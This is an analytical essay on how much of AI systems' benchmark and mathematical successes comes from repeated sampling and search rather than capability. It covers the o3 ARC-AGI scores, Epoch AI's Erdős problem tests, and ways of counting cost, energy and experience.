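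Repeated sampling improves a model's chance of success only when combined with a way to choose among the samples. Without one, a thousand samples give the same chance of success as one, and a perfect checker adds nothing if there is only one sample to check. Together, N samples and a selector can multiply the chance of success by at most N.

How much credit the model deserves for a correct answer found by repeated sampling depends on how that answer is selected. A majority vote uses no knowledge of the question, so it can't reliably pick out a correct answer that the model produces rarely while favouring another. If a vote over many samples succeeds, the right answer was very probably the model's most common one already, and the extra samples revealed this. The credit then belongs mostly to the model, even if only 5% of its samples were right.

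With a checker, repeated sampling can succeed even if only one answer in 10,000 is right, but the knowledge of what counts as right may come from outside the model. When it does, it is more accurate to credit the whole system than the model. The amount of outside help varies. A proof checker contains a great deal of other people's work. But every human solver of an ARC puzzle also tests rules on the example pairs, so it seems fair to count that testing as part of solving the puzzle.

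Measuring how much repetition contributed in a particular case requires comparing the success rate of a single attempt with the final score. On an ARC puzzle, whatever repetition can't explain has to come from some kind of guidance, whether from reasoning about the puzzle or from similar puzzles in the training data.

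## Whether the o3 score came from brute force

OpenAI and ARC Prize never published the o3 preview's score with a single attempt at each puzzle, which would show most directly how much the result depended on repetition. The smallest published run used six samples. People debating brute force have had to rely on the two published scores and later tests of related models.

### Chollet's reading and Ord's

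In ARC Prize's December 2024 report, Chollet wrote that o3's scores weren't just the result of brute-force computing. He thinks of an ordinary language model as a store of millions of small programs learned from human writing. A prompt fetches one and the model runs it. That can make a model very skilled at familiar tasks, but the program for a new ARC puzzle isn't in the store, so the solver has to assemble one from parts. In his view, GPT-3 scored 0% and GPT-4o scored 5% because they could fetch programs but not assemble them.

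He suggested that o3 does the assembling while it answers. On this view, a chain of thought is a program in ordinary language, and o3 searches among possible chains, backing out of dead ends, while a second model presumably judges which ones look promising. He compared this with the way AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, searches possible moves. He thought the method had a weakness, because only another model can judge a plan in words, and it may judge badly when the puzzle is unfamiliar. A solver that writes Python programs can instead test them by running them on the example grids.

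Chollet said he was speculating when he described o3 as running an enormous search through possible programs. Pfister and Jud, who attribute none of the score to intelligence, quote that description to explain why the run cost so much, so the most and least favourable readings of the score rest on the same guess.

The philosopher Toby Ord's objection doesn't depend on that guess. Ord (2025) called the larger run "preposterous". It made 1,024 attempts of about 137 pages each, or 43 million words per puzzle, roughly the length of the Encyclopaedia Britannica. His ten-year-old could solve such puzzles in about four minutes. He allowed that the result was something, but "not how intelligence solves the puzzle". His complaint also applies, less strongly, to the smaller run, which produced about 250,000 words per puzzle.

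ARC Prize made much the same argument three months before the o3 announcement, in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), which is about o3's predecessor. It said that a system isn't intelligent if it "needs 100 guesses first", and that people see a handful of possible rules and check them. But a guess in the ordinary sense gets marked right or wrong, and nobody marked o3's samples before it gave its answer.

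### The logarithmic cost axis

Ord made his case more fully in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). OpenAI had introduced o1 with a chart on which each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the amount of computing by a constant factor, and ARC Prize plotted the o3 results the same way.

Suppose a system scores 20% at $1 a puzzle, 30% at $10, 40% at $100 and 50% at $1,000. On a chart with a logarithmic cost axis, these points lie on a rising straight line, which looks like healthy progress. On an ordinary axis a metre long, the score would rise from 20% to 40% within the first ten centimetres and gain only ten more points over the other ninety. Ord objects that the logarithmic axis hides how quickly the gains shrink as spending rises.

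Plain repeated sampling also gives a nearly straight line, so a straight line from a new system is no evidence that it does better than repetition. Ord didn't conclude that o1 or o3 was brute force. He guessed that o1 did better than repetition, since OpenAI would hardly have spent so long developing it otherwise, but he thought the published data gave little support either way.

He also pointed out that nobody had tested o1 and o3 at the same cost. The cheaper o3 run used more than ten times as much computing as the cheapest o1 setting, and the more expensive one used more than 1,000 times as much. A higher score at a higher cost could mean a better system, or the same kind of system using more computing.

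ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) lists the average number of tokens per puzzle, which allows a rough check:

| System | Tokens per puzzle | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1, low setting | 7,000 | 20.5% |
| o1, medium | 13,000 | 31% |
| o1, high | 22,000 | 35% |
| o3 preview, 6 samples | 335,000 | 75.7% |
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples | 57 million | 87.5% |

o1 gained about 8.8 points per doubling of tokens between its low and high settings. Going from 22,000 tokens to 335,000 takes nearly four more doublings, so a straight line through the o1 scores would reach about 70% there, compared with o3's 75.7%. But o1's gains slowed to 5.3 points per doubling between medium and high, and at that rate it would reach only about 56%. So o3 probably scored about 6 to 20 points higher than o1 would have with as many tokens, but this estimate extrapolates to fifteen times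 the token count of o1's last data point.

In January 2025, Ord thought that o3 had probably improved on o1's trend. By April, ARC Prize had raised its cost estimate for the smaller run from $20 a puzzle to $200, which moved o3 to the right on the chart and left it barely above the trend. Ord then thought that training on ARC puzzles could easily explain the remaining gap. ARC Prize has since cut its estimate again, which moves o3 most of the way back. The token counts in the table don't depend on these estimates, although a token from a bigger model takes more computing.

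Reaching the same scores for a third of the cost moves the whole curve to the left, which Ord regards as modest progress when costs rise exponentially. He would have been more impressed by a higher plateau or a steeper slope. His example of a steeper slope is alpha-beta pruning, which lets game-playing programs skip moves that can't affect their choice. The computation still grows exponentially with the number of moves the program looks ahead, but the exponent is halved, so the program can look about twice as far ahead with the same computation. Two data points for the o3 preview aren't enough to tell whether it has a higher plateau or merely a bigger budget.

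### How 1,024 samples became one answer

OpenAI has not published how it combined the preview's samples, but it had described two methods for o1. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% of the problems on AIME, an exam for the best American high-school mathematicians, with one sample per problem. Taking a majority vote among 64 samples raised this to 83%, and ranking 1,000 samples with a model trained to rate solutions gave 93%.

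Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) that o3 used a vote among separate answers. At o1's list price, $5,000 would buy about 80 million tokens. No model could write a single chain of thought that long, which is why people imagined an elaborate search. But split among 1,024 answers, the tokens come to about 78,000 each, which a model can write in one pass. Lambert later noticed ARC Prize's token counts, which gave about 55,000 per answer. He also cited a report that o1 pro, which OpenAI was already selling, picks the most common of several answers. He found no evidence of tree search and called Chollet's comparison with AlphaZero misguided.

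Melanie Mitchell also understood the method as a vote. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* she replaced her earlier phrase "brute-force compute" with "heuristic search", because a trained model generates each chain of thought in an "intelligent" way. In January 2025, ARC Prize still described o3's method as search plus sampling, though it admitted that it had to speculate.

The o3 preview's final answers were probably chosen by vote, though this isn't settled. If so, the correct grid had to be among the model's most common answers on about seven puzzles in eight, and the score reflects the model's own ability. If a scoring model chose the answers, it may have picked out correct ones that came up rarely, and some of the score would be due to the scoring model. Neither method had access to the correct grid, so in both cases the system wasn't simply guessing until someone told it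 to stop.

### What the extra samples bought

The more expensive run repeated the same kind of reasoning more times and gained only about 1.6 percentage points per doubling of compute. Points are harder to gain near the top of a scale, so comparing odds is fairer. The odds of solving a puzzle are about 3.1 to 1 at a score of 75.7% and 7 to 1 at 87.5%.

| What increased | Effect on the score | Odds multiplied, per doubling |
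|---|---|---|
| Length of o1's reasoning | 20.5% to 35% | 1.56 |
| Number of o3 samples | 75.7% to 87.5% | 1.12 |
| Number of GPT-4o programs in Greenblatt's method | about 3 points per doubling, near 50% | 1.13 |

By this measure, o3 improved with more samples about as slowly as GPT-4o improved with more programs, and much more slowly than o1 improved with longer reasoning. The comparison is rough because it mixes different sets of puzzles. Still, o3's rise from 75.7% to 87.5% seems to have come from taking more samples.

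Taking more samples can make a vote more accurate even when the model's probability of giving each answer stays the same. Suppose that 30% of the samples for a puzzle give the right grid, 20% agree on one wrong grid, and the rest are all different. With six samples, the right grid gets more votes than any other only 47% of the time. With 1,024, it practically always does, because chance affects the result less.

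The 75.7% is much harder to attribute to repetition. Taking six samples can multiply the chance of solving a puzzle by at most six, so a single sample must have been right at least an eighth of the time on average, which is two and a half times GPT-4o's 5%. If the selector was a vote, the single-sample success rate must be far higher, because a right answer that turns up once in six tries usually loses. Most of the work wasn't blind repetition but happened inside the samples, where the model used 42,000 words to reason about a puzzle. Ord may well find that preposterous too.

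### Could more computing have got GPT-4 there?

Chollet wrote that throwing more compute at GPT-4 could not have produced these results. His next sentences are about training a bigger version of the same design on more data. If he meant that kind of compute, he has good support, because years of larger models raised the score only from 0% to 5%.

The claim that more computing could not have brought older models near o3's score is doubtful if it refers to test-time compute. Greenblatt's program-writing method raised GPT-4o's score on the semi-private set from 5% to 43%. In a report on the 2024 competition, Chollet and colleagues estimated that such an approach could reach 85% with about 100 million programs per puzzle and a budget of several million dollars for 100 puzzles. If they are right, a model of GPT-4's generation could have come close to the score of the larger o3 run through computing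 alone.

Nobody has tested the estimate, which assumes that the gains would continue for about 15 more doublings. Similar curves flatten out on other tests. GPT-4o also got a lot of help from Greenblatt's prompts and program checks, while o3 had a very simple prompt and, as far as outsiders know, ran no code. o3 needed about 100,000 times fewer attempts than the estimate for GPT-4o, though its attempts were very long. Greenblatt's result refutes the idea that more computing can't help an older model, but it also shows how much better o3's individual attempts must have been.

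Another, less flattering explanation for the jump is that o3 got better at reading large grids. Mikel Bober-Irizar's *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* attributes models' failures to grid size. A language model reads a grid as one long string of digits, so two cells that touch vertically may be 60 tokens apart. Models before o3 did well on small puzzles and poorly on those with more than about 512 cells in the example grids, while people's success didn't depend on size. For o3 the limit was perhaps 4,096 cells. Most ARC puzzles have around 1,000, so a modest gain in reading large grids could make most of the test solvable at once.

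Bober-Irizar took 39 puzzles that o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, had solved and doubled every row and column, which leaves each puzzle's rule largely unchanged. o1-mini then solved only eight of them. He concludes that ARC may have understated the reasoning of earlier models and overstated o3's leap. The result weakens Chollet's claim that earlier models failed because they couldn't adapt, but it doesn't show that o3's score came from brute force.

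### The model that OpenAI released

The released o3 scored 41% and 53% on ARC-AGI-1, well below the preview. But 53% was still nearly double the ceiling of about 30% that ARC Prize regarded as usual for models that write a single chain of thought, and ARC Prize had counted seven puzzles without a response as wrong. The released model had no direct training on ARC puzzles, although ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure was likely because the puzzles are public. So o3 kept a good part of its ability without the special training or a thousand samples.

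The sceptics' best evidence is that the same model scored only 1.9% and 2.9% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The brute-force program that won the 2020 competition lost about nine tenths of its score between the two tests, and o3 lost an even larger share. People's scores hardly changed. Earlier researchers had put average human performance on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles at 64%, and the average tester on ARC-AGI-2 scored 60%. The two groups of people were recruited differently, but that is unlikely to hide a drop as large as o3's.

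ARC Prize also found that the released models' early answers were more often right, and that wrong answers tended to use more tokens. On puzzles the models solved at both the medium and high settings, they consistently used more tokens at the high setting. At that setting, o3 returned answers for only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize refused to rank the result because the missing puzzles were probably the harder ones.

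A blind search would show the same pattern, because it finds short rules early and runs much longer when the rule is long. The pattern therefore doesn't rule out brute force. People also take longer over questions they end up getting wrong. The pattern does suggest that longer reasoning often doesn't help when a puzzle is too hard for the model, which fits the small gain from the preview's extra samples.

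### Whether the models find the intended rules

A solver can produce the right grid for the wrong reason. Mitchell's group (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested for this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles built around ideas such as "inside and outside". They asked the released o3 and two rival models for the output grid and the rule behind it on 480 test cases, then classified each rule by hand as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or wrong.

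In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead proposed finding the numbers that appear least often, sorting them and returning the second smallest. This rule fits the examples and gave the right grid, even though the numbers are only codes for colours and their order means nothing.

o3 got 75.6% of the grids right with text input, slightly more than people's 73%. About 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. The models' rules also mentioned cells, rows and numbers more often, while people wrote about objects and shapes.

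The gap between o3 and people is less certain than it looks. The researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the human rules behind correct answers. If all of those rules were bad, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. People also saw the tasks as pictures, while the models saw them as digits, which makes numerical shortcuts easier. But the stated rule matched the submitted grid in over 90% of the cases Beger and colleagues checked, so it is a reasonable guide to how the model reached its answer.

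Accuracy can also understate a model's ability. When o3 received the puzzles as images, it got only 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles, so it often understood a puzzle without producing the correct grid.

This study tested the released model and took one answer per puzzle, so it can't show what the preview did. It makes a purely blind process unlikely, because a program that accepts any rule fitting the examples wouldn't favor the rule the designer intended, and o3 mostly found that rule. The study also shows why a correct grid is weaker evidence than it seems.

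*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) checks the same thing without relying on stated rules. It uses 1,600 newly generated puzzles with ten test grids each, so a lucky shortcut would probably fail on at least one grid. The best openly available model tested got 63% of the grids right but solved all ten on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If its successes on each grid were independent, it would have solved all ten on only about 1% of the puzzles. So it apparently had the rule for some puzzles, but for many others it had something that worked only some of the time. Mondorf and colleagues also found that, inside the models, puzzles cluster by the operation they require, such as moving or recolouring objects, even when the rules differ a good deal, which blind enumeration wouldn't produce.

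### How likely the score was on each hypothesis

The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the score was if the preview could adapt to new puzzles, compared with how likely it was if it couldn't. A system that can adapt might score anywhere from about 60%, like the average person, to 97% or 98%, like the two people who first tried the private puzzles. The preview's 75.7% is well within that range.

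A system can be unable to adapt in several ways, and these predict different scores. One is blind search through short rules, which had solved at most about half of the private puzzles. Shieber's sampling argument already made 75.7% very unlikely for a system that solves half of such puzzles, and an exact calculation puts the chance below one in a million. The score is therefore overwhelming evidence against the idea that o3 was doing this kind of search.

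Leaked answers would also explain a high score. The semi-private puzzles had already gone through companies' servers, although a test prompt contains the puzzle and not its solution. Chollet and colleagues treat a result as suspect if the scores on the public and semi-private sets differ by more than ten points. The o3 preview's scores differed by 7.1 points in the smaller run and 4 in the larger one, so it passed this check, but the check wouldn't catch a model that had seen both sets.

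The strongest rival explanation is that o3 was skilled specifically at ARC-style puzzles. OpenAI had trained the preview on 300 of them, and systems built for the test had done well with far less computing. The best entries in the 2024 competition scored around 55%, and ARC Prize noted in its o3 report that a large ensemble of low-compute entries could reach 81%. It is therefore quite possible for a system well prepared for these puzzles to score 75.7%. Such a system still has to work out a new rule for each puzzle, so it adapts a little, but only within a narrow family of puzzles.

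As an invented but plausible example, suppose the chance of scoring 75% or more is 0.4 for a system that adapts broadly, 0.2 for an ARC specialist and practically zero for blind search. Someone who thought all three equally likely beforehand should now rule out blind search and modestly favour broad adaptation over the specialist, by two to one. o3's results elsewhere slightly strengthen the case for broad adaptation. Lambert pointed out that it had also raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from 2% to 25%, which training on coloured grids can't explain.

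The larger run adds little evidence about whether the o3 preview was a specialist or a broad adapter. Given that it scored 75.7% with six samples, we would expect a gain of about ten points from 172 times the computing in either case, so the likelihood ratio for that step is close to one. With only 100 puzzles, each score also has a margin of error of six to eight points, and Mitchell thought the set was too small for strong conclusions.

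The ARC-AGI-2 result, however, is evidence against broad adaptation. If a broad adapter has a 0.1 chance of scoring below 3% and a specialist has a 0.6 chance, the odds go from two to one in favour of broad adaptation to three to one against it. This overstates the change, because the model that scored below 3% wasn't the preview, but even half of that evidence would make the odds roughly even.

ARC Prize takes a position between the two readings. *ARC Prize 2025* credits reasoning models with some fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and with adapting to tasks "somewhat removed" from their existing knowledge. But it also reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC colour names in its reasoning although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC material. The foundation thinks this familiarity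 helps current models on both tests but can't say by how much.

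## Costly searches for answers nobody had

Somebody knew the answer to every ARC puzzle before o3 tried it, and a person could have found it for a few dollars. The case for the capability view is stronger when an expensive search finds something that no person had found, because there is no cheaper human to compare the machine with. One way to run such a search is to have a language model propose candidates, score them with a program, and give the best ones back to the model as material for the next round.

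### How the loop works

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which the company published in December 2023, ran this loop on the cap set problem. Write down every row of eight digits in which each digit is 0, 1 or 2. There are 3^8 = 6,561 such rows. Three rows form a line if, at every position, their digits are either all the same or all different. The problem is to choose as many rows as possible without choosing any line. The largest known choice had 496 rows. FunSearch worked like this:

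1. The researchers wrote a program that goes through the rows in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't complete a line. They left out the function that assigns the priorities.
2. The language model saw earlier versions of that function and wrote a new one.
3. A computer ran the new function and counted the rows in the resulting set.
4. Functions that worked went into a database, and later prompts drew mostly on those with high scores.

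After about a million proposals it had found a set of 512 rows. Only 4 of the 140 runs got that far.

The loop can do much better than plain repeated sampling. Suppose a solution takes ten improvements in a row, and each proposal has a 1 in 100 chance of making the next one. A model that starts from scratch each time has a 1 in 10^20 chance of making all ten on each attempt. A loop that keeps each improvement needs about 100 proposals per step, or 1,000 in all. But this only works if the score rises with partial progress.

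DeepMind's AlphaEvolve followed in 2025. It used stronger models, changed whole programs instead of one function, and needed thousands of proposals instead of the millions FunSearch had needed. Its results included a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for the standard method from 1969.

Such loops suit problems whose answer is an object that a program can score. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that most open problems in mathematics instead ask for a proof of a general statement, so they require proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Lean accepts or rejects a proof and gives no partial credit for a promising one, although a model can split a proof into smaller claims and check them one at a time.

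### Sixty-eight problems at $300 each

Paul Erdős posed hundreds of mathematical problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues them. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He did this because many of the Erdős problems that AI had already solved were obscure and could be solved with well-known techniques.

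One of the 68 concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two groups of numbers have the same sum. Powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, form such a set. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set is at least some fixed fraction of the largest in a set of the same number of powers of two, starting from 1. GPT-6 Astra disproved this.

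The research group Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The models worked without human help or internet access but had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. Astra solved two conjectures, at $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then let Astra try again with larger budgets and different settings, and Astra ended up with five solutions. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the same figures and puts the total cost of all attempts at over $220,000.

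The cost per solution depends enormously on what goes into the bill:

| Attempts in the bill | Total cost | Solutions | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two successes in the benchmark run | $465 | 2 | $233 |
| The whole benchmark run | about $20,000 | 2 | about $10,000 |
| The cheapest success on each of the five problems | $1,586 | 5 | $317 |
| Every attempt | over $220,000 | 5 | over $44,000 |

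Astra's 14 successful attempts, counting repeats, cost $4,566, or about 2% of the total spent. The other 98% or so went to attempts that failed.

The $20,000 figure is also too low, because the benchmark run actually cost about $37,000. Epoch AI's software priced Astra's usage at an older model's rates, about half of Astra's own, so attempts that hit the $300 limit had really used $545 to $572. The pricing error also let Astra solve the sum problem for $405, but Epoch AI left that solution out of the benchmark score because it went over the limit.

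More attempts helped on some problems and not on others. Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four. It solved the sum problem in two of four attempts, and two other problems in one of three attempts each. Of the rest, 56 had two to five completed attempts each, 172 in total, and Astra solved none of them. If Astra had a one-in-three chance per attempt on even six of those 56, the chance of it failing every attempt on those six would be below 1 in 1,000. So most of the 56 were probably well out of its reach at these budgets, and there is little sign that it succeeds just by trying often enough.

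Most of the searching happened within individual attempts. OpenAI's list price for Astra is $50 per million output tokens, so $300 buys at most six million, about a hundred times the length of an o3 sample. Within that budget, the model can test an approach in Lean and try another if it fails.

### What the labs have disclosed about bigger searches

The mathematician Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture, which Adamczewski and Bloom quote, that "successes are announced and failures are not". Costs and human help often go unreported too. The disclosures about the best-known results of 2026 are uneven:

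| Result | Computing disclosed | Failures disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten OpenAI results, August | about $2,000 in total, at list prices | none |
| Navier–Stokes, September | about 130 billion output tokens | about 300 billion tokens over all the problems tried |
| OpenAI's results on 372 problems, October | about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result | about 4,000 problems tried |
| Matrix multiplication, October and November | no separate figure | none |
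| Riemann hypothesis, November | none | none |

The August figure comes from OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and covers the tokens needed to find the solutions. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't mentioned how many problems it had spent money on without solving them.

The Navier–Stokes search is the best documented of the expensive ones. The question is whether the standard equations of fluid motion can break down, with speeds becoming infinite in a finite time. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 copies of an unreleased model, exchanging messages as agents, proved that the equations can break down. The agents took 88 hours and used 130 billion tokens, about 2,300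 times what the larger o3 run used on one puzzle. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). At Astra's list price, the tokens would cost $6.5 million, though the model used was a different, stronger one.

OpenAI's staff steered the search considerably. They asked some groups of agents for a proof and others for a disproof. After about a hundred agents solved an easier problem, about fluids without viscosity, the staff decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents over from other problems and showed them the solution to the easier problem. Later they used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and shared them among the groups. This was the same propose-and-feed-back loop, except that people did part of the scoring.

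The October results took much less steering. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that each result took three hours on average. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, convert this very roughly to between $100 and $1,000 per result and count 372 problems with results out of 4,000 tried. If the failures cost as much as the successes and OpenAI's average leaves them out, the cost per result would be about $1,100 to $11,000. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and published its prompts for only ten proofs.

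In October, OpenAI's model proved that the work needed to multiply n-by-n matrices need grow no faster than n to the power 9/4, and in November it proved that no lower exponent is possible. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes how several human mathematicians soon proved the October result in their own ways. The computer scientist Amir Shpilka also wrote it up with an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026). So people could follow the idea quickly once it existed. The cost of finding it doesn't seem to be public.

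The cost of proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out, doesn't settle the question either. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof in November, but he hasn't disclosed how much of the company's computing it took, according to Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026). He has said more about how he and Claude divided the work. In a letter quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he writes that he had the two of them combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and that he found the right place to carry them over to. After that, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

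### Blind search could not have got there

A proof is equally good however much it cost to find. Lean checks a proof from a $47 attempt the same way it checks one from a $5 million search, and mathematicians can build on either.

The proofs are also much better evidence against blind search than any ARC score. Even the imaginary computer from the discussion of lookup tables, guessing blindly for the age of the universe, would only get through strings of about 20 characters from a 100-symbol alphabet. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines long.

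That length exaggerates the difficulty, since Lean proofs are often bloated. Epoch AI mentions an earlier AI result whose proof took 18 pages in English and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a theorem that the English version could cite. But even if the Riemann proof shrank a millionfold, to 17 lines of 40 characters, there would still be 10^1360 strings of that length. Whatever found the proof had guidance at nearly every step, and no budget could have replaced it.

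Failures don't weaken this argument, though they would on a multiple-choice exam. With four options per question, guessing would get about 17 answers right out of 68, so a score of 2 is worse than chance. But nobody gets 2 proofs right out of 68 by guessing, and even one long, correct proof of an open conjecture is overwhelming evidence that something guided the search.

### Where the guidance came from

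People who judge intelligence by efficiency can accept all this and still ask how much of the guidance the system had before the search began. Chollet's formula gives a system less credit for any part of the solution it already contains, and these models were trained on most of published mathematics.

Some of the 2026 proofs rely heavily on earlier work. Scientific American reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach that the agents used on Navier–Stokes. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May, it used existing tools, though apparently no one had applied them to that problem before. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman said that AIs can try all known methods and also "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than mathematicians. By his description,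 the AIs' advantage is partly that they can keep searching for longer, which is close to what the efficiency side suspects.

But this supports their case less than they might hope. Chollet counts only the knowledge that bears on the solution. The literature can't have contained all of that knowledge, because the problem stayed open even though every mathematician could read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. People also prove many theorems by combining known methods in new ways. And Astra doesn't seem to have repeated one remembered trick, at least on the conjecture it solved six times, because Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression is that the six solutions contain three different arguments.

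The prior-knowledge objection is stronger against what people infer from the results. A system that needs most of mathematics in its training data to prove a theorem might learn an unfamiliar subject slowly, and the proof is no evidence either way. Chollet defines intelligence in terms of learning, so someone who accepts his definition can admire the proof and still reserve judgment about the system's intelligence.

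The Navier–Stokes agents sent each other 2.7 million messages, and the search changed direction when the easier problem was solved. The system as a whole, including staff, was using what it learned along the way. Another of the efficiency side's complaints about o3, that its samples probably learned nothing from one another, therefore doesn't apply here.

### Whether failed attempts count

The price of a solution depends on whether the buyer knows in advance that Astra can solve the problem. Astra solved one Erdős conjecture in all six of its attempts, at an average of $159, so a mathematician who wanted that conjecture solved would pay about $159, regardless of the money spent on 56 other conjectures. But someone who wanted a solution to some problem on Bloom's list, without knowing which ones Astra can solve, should expect to pay thousands of dollars, because that price includes the failed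 attempts.

Any estimate of a system's ability should also count its failures. Two solutions in two attempts is a very different record from two in 68, but these records look the same if a lab publishes only its successes. The number of attempts matters as much on the capability view as on the efficiency view, because the capability view defines intelligence as success over a wide range of tasks.

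Within a single search, the failed attempts can't be separated from the successful one. FunSearch reached its 512 rows by improving on functions that had done worse. OpenAI's agents used about 170 billion tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes, and some of those went into the easier solution that guided the main effort. Counting only the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes leaves out part of what made the proof possible.

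If the cost of the machine's failed attempts counts, the cost of people's failed attempts should count too. One mathematician on $100,000 a year, working on Navier–Stokes since Jean Leray's paper of 1934, would have cost over $9 million by now, and far more than one person has worked on it, so OpenAI's search was probably cheaper than the human effort. But much of the human effort ended in published partial results, which the machine then used free of charge. Those decades of work therefore count both as a cost of the human attempt and as the machine's prior knowledge, and there is no obvious rule for dividing them between the two.

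The efficiency side's usual measure also fails here. ARC Prize can compare a system's cost with the few dollars a person needs to solve the same puzzle, but no person had finished a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alessandro Maria Masullo has a 940-page draft of a different proof, written without AI, but he says it is far from ready. If he completes it, there will be a human cost to compare with the machine's, provided Anthropic publishes the machine's cost.

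## Which resource to count: money, energy, time or experience

Whether a person or a machine does the same task more efficiently depends on which resource is counted, and the same is true of two models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, costs two and a half times as much per token as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave both models 61 points on its Intelligence Index and found Astra 75% more expensive per task. Astra must therefore have used roughly 30% fewer tokens for the same score, so it is more efficient than Sol in tokens but less efficient in dollars.

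### Money, computing and time

A buyer deciding whether to use a system needs to know its price in dollars, but the price is a poor guide to how the system works because the seller sets it. A reader commenting on Gary Marcus's *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) complained that a lab can improve its price per task simply by lowering its prices.

Counting computing operations would avoid that problem, but no such count exists for people, and outsiders usually see only the number of tokens a model writes. If Astra is much larger than Sol, it may have done more computing while writing fewer tokens.

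Elapsed time is easy to measure for both people and models, and somebody waiting for an answer may care about nothing else. *ARC-AGI-3* puts the average human time at about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. The larger o3 run therefore took about 28 times as long as a person on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, although it cost about 900 times as much. The time ratio is smaller because o3's samples could run in parallel.

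### Energy

Brains and chips both use energy, and the amount they use doesn't depend on wages or prices. Winchell (2025), in *Can machines think efficiently?*, proposes adding energy use to the Turing test. The interrogator questions two players, one of whom is trying to deceive. An imaginary meter, which Winchell calls a psychoergometer, shows the interrogator how much energy each player used for each answer.

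His reason is that different processes can produce the same text. A person who copies a machine's answer sends the same characters as a person who thought of it, and the difference would show only in the energy used. An interrogator with the meter sees the answer and also has evidence of how much searching went into it.

Energy works less well as a measure of intelligence. In one of Winchell's examples, a calculator, a person and a language model each add 34,957 and 70,764. The calculator answers almost at once, the person takes about 30 seconds, and the model passes the sum to a mathematics program. All three get 105,721. The calculator presumably uses the least energy, but hardly anyone would call it the most intelligent of the three. Winchell mostly wants to find the right tool for each job, and he would happily give a crow a task it can do with less energy than a person.

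He also counts the energy needed to maintain the knowledge behind an answer. Block's lookup table would do very badly on this measure because maintaining all its entries would take so much energy.

Winchell admits that nobody can build his meter, but suggests that a device measuring part of the energy might be enough. Google has published a method for measuring the energy used by an AI prompt that accounts for idle machines and how busy the chips actually are. The same question about idle time applies to human brains. A brain uses about 20 watts whether its owner is solving a puzzle or daydreaming, so one could attribute all 20 watts to the puzzle or almost none.

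Energy limits how much computing a brain can do. Landauer's principle, which Winchell cites, sets a minimum energy for erasing each bit of information. At body temperature, a brain running on 20 watts can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. That limit is much too high to settle whether o3 did more computing than a person does on the same puzzle.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation launched its third test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026 and built it around experience. Chollet's 2019 formula includes experience but not computing, time or energy. The test consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

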